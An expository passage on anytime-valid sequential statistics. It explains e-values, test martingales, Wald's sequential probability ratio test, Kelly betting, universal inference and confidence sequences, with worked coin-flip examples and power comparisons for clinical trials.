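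Suppose a learner's wealth peaked at 100 and has since fallen to 3. A test at the 5 percent level still rejects, because the wealth passed 20. The learner may also report 1/100 as a p-value, since one divided by the highest wealth so far is a p-value that holds at every stopping time. But it may not report 100 as an e-value. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues show that the square root of the highest wealth has an expected value of at most 2. Half of that square root, here 5, is therefore a valid e-value, provided the learner chose this conversion in advance rather than picking the larger of 3 and 5 afterwards.

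### Whether a valid method needs a martingale

Sequential methods have repeatedly relied on nonnegative supermartingales since the 1940s. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues found that, in a precise sense, no other construction can do better. They call a method admissible if no other method with the same guarantee always gives evidence at least as strong and sometimes gives stronger evidence, and inadmissible otherwise.

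Even a test that involves no betting corresponds to a betting strategy. For example, suppose a test rejects the fair coin if six flips all match. Before the first flip, a fair coin has a 1/32 chance of being rejected. The chance is still 1/32 after the first flip, because there is nothing yet for it to match. Each later match doubles the chance, and any mismatch reduces it to zero. If all six flips match, the chance rises to 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. Dividing the whole sequence by 1/32 gives 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, which is the wealth of a gambler who sits out the first flip and then stakes everything on each later flip matching it.

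The same construction works for any sequential test of a simple null hypothesis that has some chance of rejecting. The probability that the test will ever reject, given the record so far, is a martingale, because the expected value of the next probability equals the current one. Dividing this probability by its starting value gives a test martingale, which reaches its highest possible value whenever the test rejects. By Ville's inequality, rejecting when the martingale reaches that value gives a test with the same guarantee, and this test never rejects later than the original. An admissible test must therefore already have this form.

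The exact result depends on the kind of method and null hypothesis. For a simple null hypothesis, an e-process is admissible if and only if it is a nonnegative martingale with an expected starting value of 1. A sequential test is admissible if and only if it rejects when such a martingale reaches 1/α, where the martingale never exceeds 1/α and always ends up at either 0 or 1/α. The wealth of the gambler who stakes one euro at a time until she has 0 or 20 euros meets these conditions.

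Despite the paper's title, p-values need a "max-martingale" rather than an ordinary martingale. A max-martingale is defined using the smallest upper bound on its future value given the record so far, instead of the expected future value. The paper's example of why ordinary martingales are not enough is a p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before the data arrive and never changed. This p-value is admissible, because making it any smaller would break its guarantee, but it is not one divided by any martingale's running maximum.

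For a composite null hypothesis, an admissible e-process must be the minimum of a family of nonnegative martingales, one for each distribution, as in the example with the two gamblers. An admissible test must likewise combine martingale tests of the individual distributions and reject only when all of them reject. These results assume that a single reference distribution gives positive probability to every finite stretch of data that the null hypothesis allows. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the paper gives an example of a minimum of two martingales that another e-process improves on.

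An admissible method is not necessarily useful. The constant process 1 is a nonnegative martingale, so it is an admissible e-process, but it never provides any evidence. The paper does not establish which martingale is best or show that every valid method uses one. For example, dividing α among infinitely many looks is valid and does not use martingales, but the theorem implies that some martingale method does at least as well.

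The theorem showed that an existing method was wasteful. An older test of whether observations are symmetric about zero multiplies the gambler's wealth by exp(x − x²/2) after an observation x. That factor is 1.65 for x = 1 and 0.22 for x = −1. Under the null hypothesis, 1 and −1 are equally likely, so the factor averages 0.94 and the gambler loses about 6 percent on average whenever an observation has size 1. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues keep the factor for positive observations and raise the factor for −1 to 2 − 1.65 = 0.35. The average is then exactly 1, and the new test martingale is never below the old process.

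### Turning a fixed-sample test into a sequential one

Forecasting whether a test will reject is also a way to build new sequential tests. Statisticians have usually assumed that being free to stop at any time reduces power, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer give an example with 100 normal observations with a standard deviation of 1 and a true mean of 0.3. The ordinary one-sided z-test of a zero mean rejects with probability 91 percent. The standard sequential test, which compares how well the null hypothesis and the alternative predict the data, rejects by observation 100 with probability 79 percent, even when it uses the true mean. The probability is 47 percent if the test has to estimate the mean along the way.

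They argue that this loss is avoidable. Start with any valid test that uses N observations, and after n of them calculate

φ_n = the probability under the null hypothesis that the test will reject at N, given the data so far.

For a test that uses its full level, φ_n starts at α and ends at 1 or 0. It is a nonnegative martingale, so its expected value is α at every stopping time. Dividing it by α gives a test martingale.

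For the z-test at the 5 percent level,

φ_n = Φ((S_n/√N − 1.645) / √r_n),

where S_n is the sum of the observations so far, r_n is the fraction still to come, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x. Suppose half of the 100 observations are in. If their sum is 15, which is what a mean of 0.3 would give on average, φ_50 is 0.42, and the gambler's wealth is 0.42/0.05, or 8.4. If the sum is 25, φ_50 is 0.89 and her wealth is 17.7. If it is 0, φ_50 is 0.01 and she has 0.2.

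"Free" here means that the sequential test loses no power at the planned N. After 100 observations, it makes the same decision as the z-test on the same data, so it has the same 91 percent power. Rejecting earlier is not free. Before observation 100, φ_n is always strictly between 0 and 1, because a sufficiently extreme last observation could still reverse the result. With coin flips, the outcome can be settled early. If the plan is to reject when 100 flips give at least 59 heads, the learner can stop at the 59th head.

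Koning and van Meer show that a learner that stops early with a value between 0 and 1 can use it as the significance level of a new test on new data. For example, a learner that stops halfway with φ_50 = 0.42 may redesign the experiment and run the next test at a level of 42 percent. The whole procedure still has an error probability of at most 5 percent, because under the null hypothesis φ_50 averages 5 percent over all the ways the first half could have gone.

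The learner can also reject as soon as φ_n passes some value γ below 1, a method that Lan, Simon and Halperin proposed for clinical trials in 1982. By Ville's inequality, the error probability is then at most α/γ. With γ = 0.9 and a 5 percent test, the bound is 5.6 percent. Starting from a 4.5 percent test brings the bound back to 5 percent. In the example with 100 observations, the power is still at least 90 percent, so allowing early rejection lowers it by about one percentage point.

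The construction may offer less for a composite null hypothesis. The learner needs a forecast for each distribution in the null and must report the lowest, which for some tests stays at 0 or α until the last observation. The one-sided z-test avoids this problem because a mean of zero always gives the lowest forecast among all means of zero or less.

The larger restriction is that N must be planned in advance, and Koning and van Meer do not recommend that everyone switch to sequential versions of classical tests. These tests usually end with a wealth of 0 if they do not reject, so a learner with a nearly convincing result at observation 100 cannot continue betting if more data arrive. The standard sequential test would still have some wealth and could continue. Their analysis also helps to explain why the standard test has lower power at observation 100. Its wealth process is the limit of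 sequential tests built from fixed-sample tests with ever larger N and ever smaller α. For a true mean of 0.5 and N = 100, the fixed-sample test that nearly matches it has a level of about 0.0000037. The standard test's bets therefore suit a learner who wants very strong evidence at a distant date, rather than one who needs 5 percent significance by observation 100.

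## Building an evidence process: likelihood ratios, mixtures and bets

Ville's inequality holds for every gambler who bets at fair odds without borrowing, however badly she bets. To detect a biased coin, she also needs to choose bets that make her wealth grow when the coin is biased. The usual starting point is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) for choosing between two simple hypotheses.

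### Wald's test

Let the null hypothesis be that the coin is fair, and the alternative that heads has probability 0.7. After t flips, the likelihood ratio Λ_t is the probability of the observed flips under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. It starts at 1. Each head multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each tail by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The learner chooses a lower boundary γ_0 and an upper boundary γ_1. It rejects the null hypothesis once Λ_t is at least γ_1, accepts it once Λ_t is at most γ_0, and otherwise flips again. Two errors are now possible. The limit on the probability of a false alarm is still α, and β is the limit on the probability of accepting the fair coin when heads has probability 0.7.

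Every sequence that ends in rejection is at least γ_1 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. Adding up all these sequences gives

1 − β′ ≥ γ_1 α′,

where α′ and β′ are the actual error probabilities. The sequences that end in acceptance give β′ ≤ γ_0(1 − α′) in the same way. Wald treated both inequalities as equalities and solved for the boundaries:

γ_1 = (1 − β)/α and γ_0 = β/(1 − α).

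If both error rates are set at 5 percent, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. The test rejects the null hypothesis after nine heads in a row, when the likelihood ratio is 20.7, and accepts it after six tails in a row, when the ratio is 0.047.

The equalities would be exact if Λ_t always landed on a boundary, but it usually overshoots. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, state that α′ is still at most α/(1 − β), β′ is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. In the example, one of the error probabilities could be as high as 5.3 percent, but not both. Using 1/α and β as the boundaries, here 20 and 0.05, keeps α′ at or below α and β′ at or below β.

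Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error probabilities as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, under either hypothesis. For the coin, ignoring overshoot, Wald's test takes about 32 flips on average if heads has probability 0.7 and about 30 if the coin is fair. A fixed-sample test with the same error probabilities needs about 62.

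The saving depends on the error limits. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated it in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* for a continuous-time version of the problem, which has no overshoot. If both errors have the same limit, Wald's test saves 41 percent of the observations at a limit of 20 percent, 51 percent at 5 percent and 58 percent at 1 percent. With equal limits, the saving is always between 36 and 75 percent, but it approaches 75 percent very slowly, and a saving of 74 percent requires a limit of about 2 × 10^−40. If the two limits differ, the saving can shrink to almost nothing under the hypothesis where the test takes longer to reach a decision.

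### The likelihood ratio as wealth

If the coin is fair, the next flip multiplies Λ_t on average by

½ × 1.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 1,

so the likelihood ratio is a test martingale. The same holds for any two distributions p_0 and p_1 that allow the same outcomes. Under p_0, the average of p_1(x)/p_0(x) is the sum of p_0(x) × p_1(x)/p_0(x), which is the sum of p_1(x), which is 1.

In betting terms, the gambler stakes 40 percent of her wealth on heads at every flip. Ramdas and colleagues point out that, conversely, every test martingale for a simple null hypothesis is the likelihood ratio of some alternative against it. Choosing how to bet is therefore the same as choosing an alternative, and someone who stakes 40 percent on heads is betting as if heads had probability 0.7, even if she never specified that alternative.

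A learner that does not need to accept the null hypothesis can drop the lower boundary and reject when Λ_t reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, this test has level α. Statisticians call it a test of power one, because Λ_t reaches the threshold with probability 1 if the alternative is true. At the 5 percent level the threshold is 20, so an unbroken run of heads leads to rejection on the ninth toss, since Λ_t is only 14.8 after eight.

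Most coins with a 0.7 chance of heads take longer than nine flips. Under the alternative, each flip changes the logarithm of the gambler's wealth on average by

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082.

Her log-wealth must reach ln 20, or 3.00, and it grows by an average of 0.082 per flip, so she needs about 36 flips. Overshoot adds a little. Her wealth is below 20 before the last flip and therefore below 28 after it, which puts the average number of flips between 36.4 and 40.5. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove more generally that, under conditions on the tails of the data, the expected time to reach a threshold b is (ln b)/μ plus an error of order at most √(ln b), where μ is the log-growth per observation. Because the expected time grows roughly with the logarithm of the threshold, halving α adds only about eight flips for this gambler.

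Fischer and Ramdas found a way to recover some of the overshoot. A gambler with 14.76 after eight heads would normally have 20.66 after another head and 8.85 after a tail, but a test at the 5 percent level rejects at 20, so she doesn't need the extra 0.66. If she bets only enough to reach 20, the bet is still fair, and a tail leaves her with 9.52. Making this adjustment at every step never delays rejection and sometimes makes it happen earlier.

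### Why gamblers maximise expected log-wealth

If heads has probability 0.7, a gambler who stakes everything on heads multiplies her expected wealth by 1.4 at each flip, compared with 1.16 if she stakes 40 percent. But the first tail then bankrupts her. After ten flips, her expected wealth is about 29 times her starting wealth, yet the probability that she is bankrupt is 97 percent. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it, because once a gambler is bankrupt, her wealth can never reflect later evidence, however strong.

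John Kelly proposed the logarithm in 1956. Wealth is a product of the factors from each round, so its logarithm is a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average log-growth settles down to its expected value. For a gambler who stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads, that value is

0.7 × ln(1 + f) + 0.3 × ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.4. The likelihood ratio is thus the best bet by this measure, and Ramdas and colleagues note that the same is true for any two simple hypotheses and at every stopping time. Leo Breiman gave a further reason in 1961. When the observations are independent and come from one distribution, maximising log-growth also minimises the expected time to reach 1/α, in the limit as α becomes small.

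These results assume that the gambler has the right alternative. Suppose she stakes 40 percent, but heads has probability 0.6. Her log-growth is then 0.6 × ln 1.4 + 0.4 × ln 0.6, or −0.002. Her wealth shrinks in the long run, even though the coin is biased in the direction she expected. The best stake for a 0.6 coin is 20 percent, which gives a log-growth of 0.020, so she would need about 150 flips to reach a wealth of 20. On a 0.7 coin, the same stake gives 0.061, about three quarters of the maximum. For this reason, gamblers who are unsure of the odds often bet less than Kelly's formula recommends.

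### When the alternative is unknown

The gambler can also divide her money among several alternatives before the first flip. Suppose she puts half of it in an account that bets on a 0.7 chance of heads and half in one that bets on 0.3. Her total wealth is the average of two test martingales, which is again a test martingale as long as she fixed the shares without looking at the data. She always has at least half of what she would have had with all her money in the better account, so she reaches 20 by the time that account alone would have reached 40. Compared with betting everything on the right alternative, she needs about eight more flips on average to reach 20, and a run of heads has to be 11 long instead of nine.

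This is the mixture method. With equal weight on every probability of heads from 0 to 1, her wealth after n flips with h heads is

2^n × h! × (n − h)!/(n + 1)!.

After 70 heads in 100 flips, the mixture's wealth is 427, compared with 3,745 for a gambler who bet on a heads probability of 0.7 from the start. After 30 heads in 100 flips, the mixture's wealth is also 427, while the other gambler has lost practically everything. Bayesians call the mixture's wealth a Bayes factor and the weights a prior distribution. Here the weights only describe how the stake is divided and don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs.

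In the plug-in method, which Wald mentioned in passing, the gambler estimates the probability of heads from the past flips before each new flip and uses that estimate as the alternative when she bets. The raw proportion of heads is a poor estimate, since after one head it equals 1 and she would stake everything on another head. A common remedy is to add one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, so that after h heads in n flips the estimate is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For the flips H, H, T, the estimates beforehand are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The flips multiply her wealth by 1, 4/3 and 1/2, so she ends with 0.67 times what she started with. The equal-weight mixture also gives 0.67, and it agrees with the plug-in method on every sequence when she uses this estimate. In general the two methods differ, but both are valid however bad the weights or estimates are.

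The estimate must be predictable, meaning that it depends only on earlier flips. Suppose the gambler also uses the current flip. If the first flip is heads, she estimates the probability of heads as 2/3, and her wealth grows from 1 to 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33. If it is tails, she estimates the probability of tails as 2/3, and her wealth again grows to 1.33. She therefore gains a third on one flip of a fair coin without any risk.

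The generalised likelihood ratio goes further and divides the highest probability that any coin gives to the whole sequence by the probability under a fair coin. After one flip it is always 2. After two flips it is 4 if they match and 1 if they don't, so its average for a fair coin is 2.5, and after 100 flips the average is about 13. After many flips, the ratio exceeds 20 whenever the z-statistic is beyond about ±2.45. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a fair coin's z-statistic eventually crosses this constant limit with probability 1. Classical tests with a fixed sample size can use this ratio because they raise the threshold. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the increase has to reflect how much more flexible the alternative is than the null hypothesis.

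Dividing the ratio by its average makes it an e-value at each fixed sample size, but this doesn't make it an e-process. After two flips, the corrected ratio is 1.6 if they match and 0.4 otherwise. If they differ, the third flip raises the ratio from 0.4 to 0.41 whichever way it lands. A learner that stops at two matching flips and otherwise takes a third gets, on average,

½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.41 = 1.005.

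The excess is tiny, but an e-process allows none. Polson and colleagues trace the failure to the correction, which depends on the full sample size. Predictions made only from past data need no such correction.

### Bets on bounded data

Many measurements are not coin flips but still have known limits, such as test scores or the share of a budget spent. Rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and let the null hypothesis be that each observation has expected value m, given the past. This allows discrete and continuous data, and it allows the spread of each observation to depend on earlier ones. No single likelihood covers all these possibilities, so the learner cannot simply write down Wald's ratio. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, use the wealth process

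K_t = (1 + λ_1(X_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − m)),

in which the gambler chooses λ_t before seeing X_t. A positive λ_t is a bet that the observation will exceed m, and a negative one that it will fall short. Since X_t − m has mean zero under the null hypothesis, each factor has mean 1. To rule out debt, no factor may be negative. The worst result for a positive bet is X_t = 0, which gives 1 − λ_t m, and the worst for a negative bet is X_t = 1, which gives 1 + λ_t(1 − m). The limits are therefore

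−1/(1 − m) ≤ λ_t ≤ 1/m.

For the fair coin, with heads as 1, tails as 0 and m = 1/2, λ_t may lie between −2 and 2, and λ_t = 0.8 gives the factors 1.4 and 0.6. If m is 0.1, the limits are −1.11 and 10. A gambler can then bet much more heavily on high values, because an observation can fall at most 0.1 below the mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every test martingale for this null hypothesis has this form.

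They choose λ_t by aiming for high expected log-wealth, for example by finding the value that would have worked best on the past observations. When the bets are small, it is close to

(mean − m)/(variance + (mean − m)²),

with the mean and variance estimated from the past. The variance makes a large difference. Take m = 0.5 and a true mean of 0.52. For coin flips the formula gives λ = 0.08, and the gambler needs about 3,700 flips to reach 20. For measurements that cluster around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives λ = 1.92, and she needs roughly 150.

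Log-growth suits a learner with no deadline. If the learner knows that the data end after n observations, what matters is whether wealth reaches the threshold by then. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, derive bets for this case from the forecast of whether the best fixed-sample test will reject. Let p be current wealth divided by the threshold, r the number of observations left and v the estimated variance. Their one-sided bet, before any cap to prevent debt, is

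λ = φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/(p√(rv)),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal quantity stays below with probability p. For 100 coin flips and a threshold of 20, the first bet is λ = 0.41. Halfway through, a gambler with a wealth of 10 bets 0.23, while one with 0.2 bets 0.75. Being behind with little time left calls for bolder bets, which a rule based on log-growth alone would not recommend. For independent observations from one distribution, the confidence intervals built from these bets become as narrow as the usual normal approximation allows, and they are also valid at every sample size chosen beforehand.

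### Null hypotheses with many distributions

The wealth process for a bounded mean is a martingale under every distribution in its null hypothesis. One-sided hypotheses are nearly as easy to handle, since the wealth of a gambler who bets only on heads is a supermartingale whenever the probability of heads is at most one half.

Now suppose the null hypothesis is that the flips are independent and heads has the same unknown probability p every time. The learner wants to detect a coin that alternates too regularly. Let a bet multiply the learner's wealth by a if the next flip is heads and by b if it is tails. Under the null, the bet must not increase wealth on average, so pa + (1 − p)b must be at most 1 for every p from 0 to 1. Setting p = 1 gives a ≤ 1, and setting p = 0 gives b ≤ 1, so no allowed bet can ever increase the learner's wealth.

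The way out is to report the wealth of the poorest gambler, as with the 0.4 and 0.6 coins, but now with one gambler betting against each p. Suppose that every gambler bets on the same alternative. Each one's wealth is then the probability of the data under that alternative, divided by their probability under the p she is betting against. The poorest is the one facing the p that fits the data best. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, turned this into a general recipe:

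1. Before each observation, use the past data to choose a distribution for it under the alternative. Multiply together the probabilities that these distributions gave to the actual outcomes.
2. After each observation, find the distribution in the null hypothesis that makes all the data so far most probable.
3. Divide the first probability by the second, and reject when the ratio reaches 1/α.

As before, the poorest gambler never has more money than the gambler who bets against the true distribution, so the ratio is an e-process even if we don't know which distribution is true.

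Suppose the learner sees the alternating flips HTHTHTHTH. In the first step, the learner gives the first flip probability 1/2, then estimates the chance that each later flip differs from the last one by adding an imaginary switch and an imaginary repeat to the past record. The estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Multiplied together with the 1/2 for the first flip, they give 1/18, or 0.056. In the second step, the best-fitting coin has a 5/9 chance of heads, which gives the sequence a probability of (5/9)⁵ × (4/9)⁴, or 0.0021. The ratio is 26.9, so the learner rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level. One flip earlier, the ratio was 16, which was too low to reject. Nine heads in a row would give a ratio below 1, because a coin that always lands heads belongs to this null hypothesis and gives that sequence probability 1.

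*Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes the ratio in machine learning terms. The null hypothesis is evaluated on the same data used to fit it, while the alternative is evaluated on data not used to fit it. This puts the alternative at a disadvantage, which keeps the test valid. According to *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), the coin e-process also covers every exchangeable sequence (one in which the order of the outcomes carries no information). The paper also says it was the first useful e-process for a null hypothesis with no useful test supermartingale in the same record.

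Universal inference is most useful where classical theory gives no threshold. Wasserman and colleagues give the example of deciding how many bell curves make up a population, where the ordinary likelihood ratio has an intractable distribution. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) uses the sequential recipe to test whether the logarithm of a density is concave. The learner has to find the best-fitting distribution again at every step, which can be slow, but the test remains valid with only an upper bound on the probability that this distribution gives the data.

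The recipe also loses precision. Wasserman and colleagues compared the classical method with the split test, a version for a single batch of data that uses half the data to choose the alternative and half to test. For the mean of a normal distribution in many dimensions, the universal confidence region has about twice the radius of the classical one. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) reports that efficiency typically falls by a factor of 2 to 4 in ordinary parametric problems. Results vary by model. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) cites two studies in which the split test was highly conservative and another that described its power as reasonable where the classical test also works.

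The reverse information projection can lose less than universal inference. Its denominator is the mixture of null distributions closest to the alternative, whereas universal inference uses the null distribution that best fits the data. If the null hypothesis is that heads has probability at most 0.5, and the alternative is 0.7, the closest distribution is the fair coin. After three heads in ten flips, the projection gives a wealth of 0.077, while universal inference gives 0.034 because it compares the alternative with a 0.3 coin. Ramdas and colleagues show that the projection always gives an e-value for a single stopping time chosen in advance. In some problems, however, the closest mixture changes with the stopping time and the resulting sequence is not an e-process, whereas universal inference always produces one.

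## Confidence sequences and what they cost in precision

A test concerns one null hypothesis, but a learner often wants an estimate with a margin of error that it can read whenever it likes. A confidence sequence supplies this. It is a sequence of intervals C_1, C_2, ..., each computed from the record so far, such that

P(θ lies in C_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where θ is the unknown quantity. An ordinary 95 percent interval offers the same probability for a single t chosen in advance. Because a bound on ever being wrong is equivalent to a bound at every stopping time, the interval on which the learner stops also contains θ with probability at least 1 − α. Howard and colleagues trace the idea to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins, and Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, credit Paulson alongside them.

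### Inverting a family of tests

Each possible value of θ has a gambler who bets against it. The learner keeps every value whose gambler's wealth has never reached 1/α. The learner needs no correction for the number of gamblers, even if there are infinitely many, because it makes an error only if it drops the true value. The gambler betting against the true value has no advantage, so by Ville's inequality the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

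Each gambler uses the equal-weight mixture from the previous section to bet against a different probability of heads. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the gamblers betting against values below 0.54 or above 0.83 have at least 20 times their starting stake. The learner's 95 percent interval excludes those values, so it runs from 0.54 to 0.83, while the usual interval for a planned 100 flips runs from 0.61 to 0.79.

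Under this rule a value that has left never returns, so the intervals can only shrink. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, use a looser rule that keeps every value whose gambler's wealth is below 1/α now, even if it was once above. The strict rule never gives wider intervals, but it assumes that θ stays the same. If θ drifts, the early data exclude its later values, and the interval may end up empty. Howard and colleagues describe an A/B testing method that discards all the data and starts again when this happens, so the experimenter goes from a precise estimate to almost none at once. Their own intervals estimate the average of the means so far, which may change, so only the looser rule makes sense for them.

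### A bound for one time, and a line for all times

How wide the intervals are depends on how the gamblers bet. To compare methods, suppose that each observation X has mean μ and satisfies

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²/2) for every number λ, given the past.

Data with mean μ are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter 1 if E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²/2) for every real λ. Their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1, for which the two sides are equal. A coin scored +1 and −1 also meets this condition, whatever its bias. If S_t is the sum of the first t deviations X − μ, then exp(λS_t − λ²t/2) is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, where λ sets the size of the bet.

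For one planned t, applying Markov's inequality once in each direction, with the best λ for that t, gives the interval sample mean plus or minus √(2 log(2/α)/t). At α = 0.05, the half-width is 0.27 at t = 100 and 0.027 at t = 10,000. The normal approximation gives 0.196 and 0.0196, but its coverage is only approximate.

A crude method is to divide α among all steps, giving step t a share of α/(t(t+1)). This widens the fixed-time half-width to √(2 log(2t(t+1)/α)/t), which for α = 0.05 is 0.51 at t = 100 and 0.067 at t = 10,000.

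Ville's inequality does better with no extra work. For a fixed λ, it implies that with probability at least 1 − α,

|S_t| < log(2/α)/λ + λt/2 for every t.

The boundary is a straight line. With λ = 0.27, the best choice for t = 100, the half-width at t = 100 is 0.27, the same as the fixed-time figure, so the freedom to stop at other times doesn't widen the interval there. At other times the interval is wider than the fixed-time one. At t = 10,000 the half-width is 0.137, five times the fixed-time figure. It never falls below λ/2, however much data arrives, because bets sized for a large effect can't profit from a small one.

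### Mixtures

The remedy is to spread the starting money over many values of λ. If the gambler uses normal weights with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ, her total wealth has a simple formula:

√(ρ/(t + ρ)) × exp(S_t²/(2(t + ρ))).

Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for S_t gives the boundary

|S_t| < √((t + ρ) log((t + ρ)/(α²ρ))).

The factor √(ρ/(t + ρ)) is the penalty for not knowing the right bet in advance. As data accumulate, only values of λ within about 1/√t of the best one do well, and the share of the initial money placed on them shrinks at the same rate. For large t, the half-width is therefore close to √(log t/t).

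The learner must choose ρ before looking at the data, which determines where the interval is tightest. Howard and colleagues criticize much earlier work for ignoring this. For α = 0.05, the best ρ is the target sample size divided by 8.2. With a target of 100, the half-width is 0.30 at t = 100 and 0.036 at t = 10,000.

Aiming a mixture too early is safer than aiming it too late. A mixture's half-width is 3.04/√t at its target and only 3.57/√t at a hundred times the target. But a mixture aimed at 10,000 observations has a half-width of 0.89 at t = 100, about three times that of a mixture aimed at 100.

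### Stitching

Stitching keeps the straight lines and changes them as time passes. Howard and colleagues build their version in four steps:

1. Divide time into stretches that double in length: 1, then 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, and so on.
2. Give each stretch its own share of α. Number the stretches k = 0, 1, 2, ..., and make the shares proportional to 1/(k + 1)^1.4, scaled to add up to α.
3. For each stretch, take the line that is best at its middle on a logarithmic scale.
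4. Draw one smooth curve above all the pieces.

Within a stretch, the line is never more than 1.5 percent above the fixed-time bound at that stretch's error level, because the sample size only doubles. There are also few stretches, and 10,000 observations only reach the fourteenth, which has an error level of α/125. The crude method's error level at that step is about α/100,000,000.

The smooth curve gives the confidence sequence

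sample mean ± 1.7 × √((log log(2t) + 0.72 × log(10.4/α))/t).

The confidence sequence's half-width at α = 0.05 is about 0.40 at t = 100 and 0.042 at t = 10,000. The double logarithm appears because the number of stretches grows like log t.

| Method, 95 percent | Half-width at t = 100 | Half-width at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, one planned time | 0.196 | 0.0196 |
| Fixed-time bound | 0.27 | 0.027 |
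| Line aimed at 100 | 0.27 | 0.137 |
| Mixture aimed at 100 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| Stitching | 0.40 | 0.042 |
| Allowance α/(t(t+1)) | 0.51 | 0.067 |

### Why the slower rate is often narrower

No method can remove the double logarithm. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sample mean of unit-variance data keeps returning to a distance of nearly √((2 log log t)/t) from the true mean. An interval centred on the sample mean would, with probability 1, exclude the true mean infinitely often if its half-width eventually stayed below that distance by some fixed percentage. Stitching can bring its leading constant as close as desired to the one in this law by using shorter stretches and an exponent nearer to 1, but this raises the constant term.

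The double logarithm grows so slowly that the constant term matters more at practical sample sizes. The stitched half-width multiplied by √t rises only from 3.99 at a hundred observations to 4.21 at ten thousand and 4.50 at ten billion.

Chugg and Ramdas give the limiting half-widths for data with variance σ² as √(σ² log t/t) for the mixture and √(2σ² log log t/t) for stitching. The second formula gives a smaller value at practically every sample size, but both omit terms that become negligible only in the limit. When those terms are included, the mixture tuned for 100 observations is narrower than the stitched interval from 11 observations to about 6.6 million. Howard and colleagues also compared a mixture with a sharper, numerically computed boundary of the log log kind, and the mixture was still narrower over about three orders of magnitude. They recommend the stitched formula only where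 a simple closed form is essential, and point out that few experiments last more than a hundred times as long as their earliest possible stopping time.

Howard and colleagues prove that for any exact mixture boundary, there are sub-Gaussian processes that cross it with probability arbitrarily close to α. Tightening the boundary at one time therefore requires loosening it at another.

These widths also assume a known limit on the spread of the data. If we know only that observations lie between 0 and 1, sub-Gaussian bounds must allow for a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes them about five times too wide for a coin that lands heads once in a hundred flips. Empirical Bernstein methods correct this by predicting each observation from the earlier ones and basing the interval's width on the sum of the squared prediction errors. The interval remains valid even if the predictions are bad, but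 it is wider. Chugg and Ramdas derive a new interval of this type. In their experiments, it is the narrowest closed-form interval for a changing mean up to about a million observations.

### What the freedom costs in a trial

A mixture tuned to exactly the right sample size has a half-width of 3.04/√t, compared with 1.96/√t for the normal approximation, so it needs (3.04/1.96)², or 2.4, times as many observations for the same precision. A learner that knows the spread of its data and needs only a given precision has no reason to collect the extra observations, since it can calculate the sample size beforehand. Being able to stop at any time is useful when the size of the effect is unknown and a large effect would let the learner stop early.

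Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, measured the loss of power by simulating a trial with up to 200 patients per group. The response rate was 30 percent on the control and 45 percent on the treatment, and the permitted false alarm rate was 2.5 percent. Their gambler bets on the difference in response between one treated and one untreated patient at a time. She stakes 31 percent of her wealth on the treatment and rejects the null hypothesis when her wealth reaches 40. They compared this test with a group sequential design of the O'Brien–Fleming type, whose thresholds they set by simulation.

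| Planned looks | Power, betting | Power, group sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.6% | 87.0% |
| 20 | 72.3% | 86.1% |

The gambler's test has lower power, and it doesn't make up for this by stopping sooner. With 20 looks, both methods used about 140 patients per group on average when the treatment worked. The gap in power ranged from 2 percentage points for large effects to 28 for small ones. A badly chosen stake reduces power further, to 12 percent when the stake was 10 percent instead of 31.

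Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the order reverses if the monitors look after every pair of patients. Betting then has a power of 75 percent and the group sequential design only 10 percent. The 10 percent looks like an artefact of failed calibration, because that design's false alarm rate was 4.3 percent when it was supposed to be at most 2.5 percent. Both of the design's figures closely fit a rule that rejects only when the first two treated patients respond and the first two controls don't, which makes the estimated variance zero and the z-statistic infinite. This happens in 4.4 percent of trials if both response rates are 30 percent, and in 9.9 percent if the treatment works. For normal data, monitors can watch continuously with a boundary of the same shape, 2.24 divided by the square root of the fraction of patients seen, and in this trial it would keep a power of about 86 percent.

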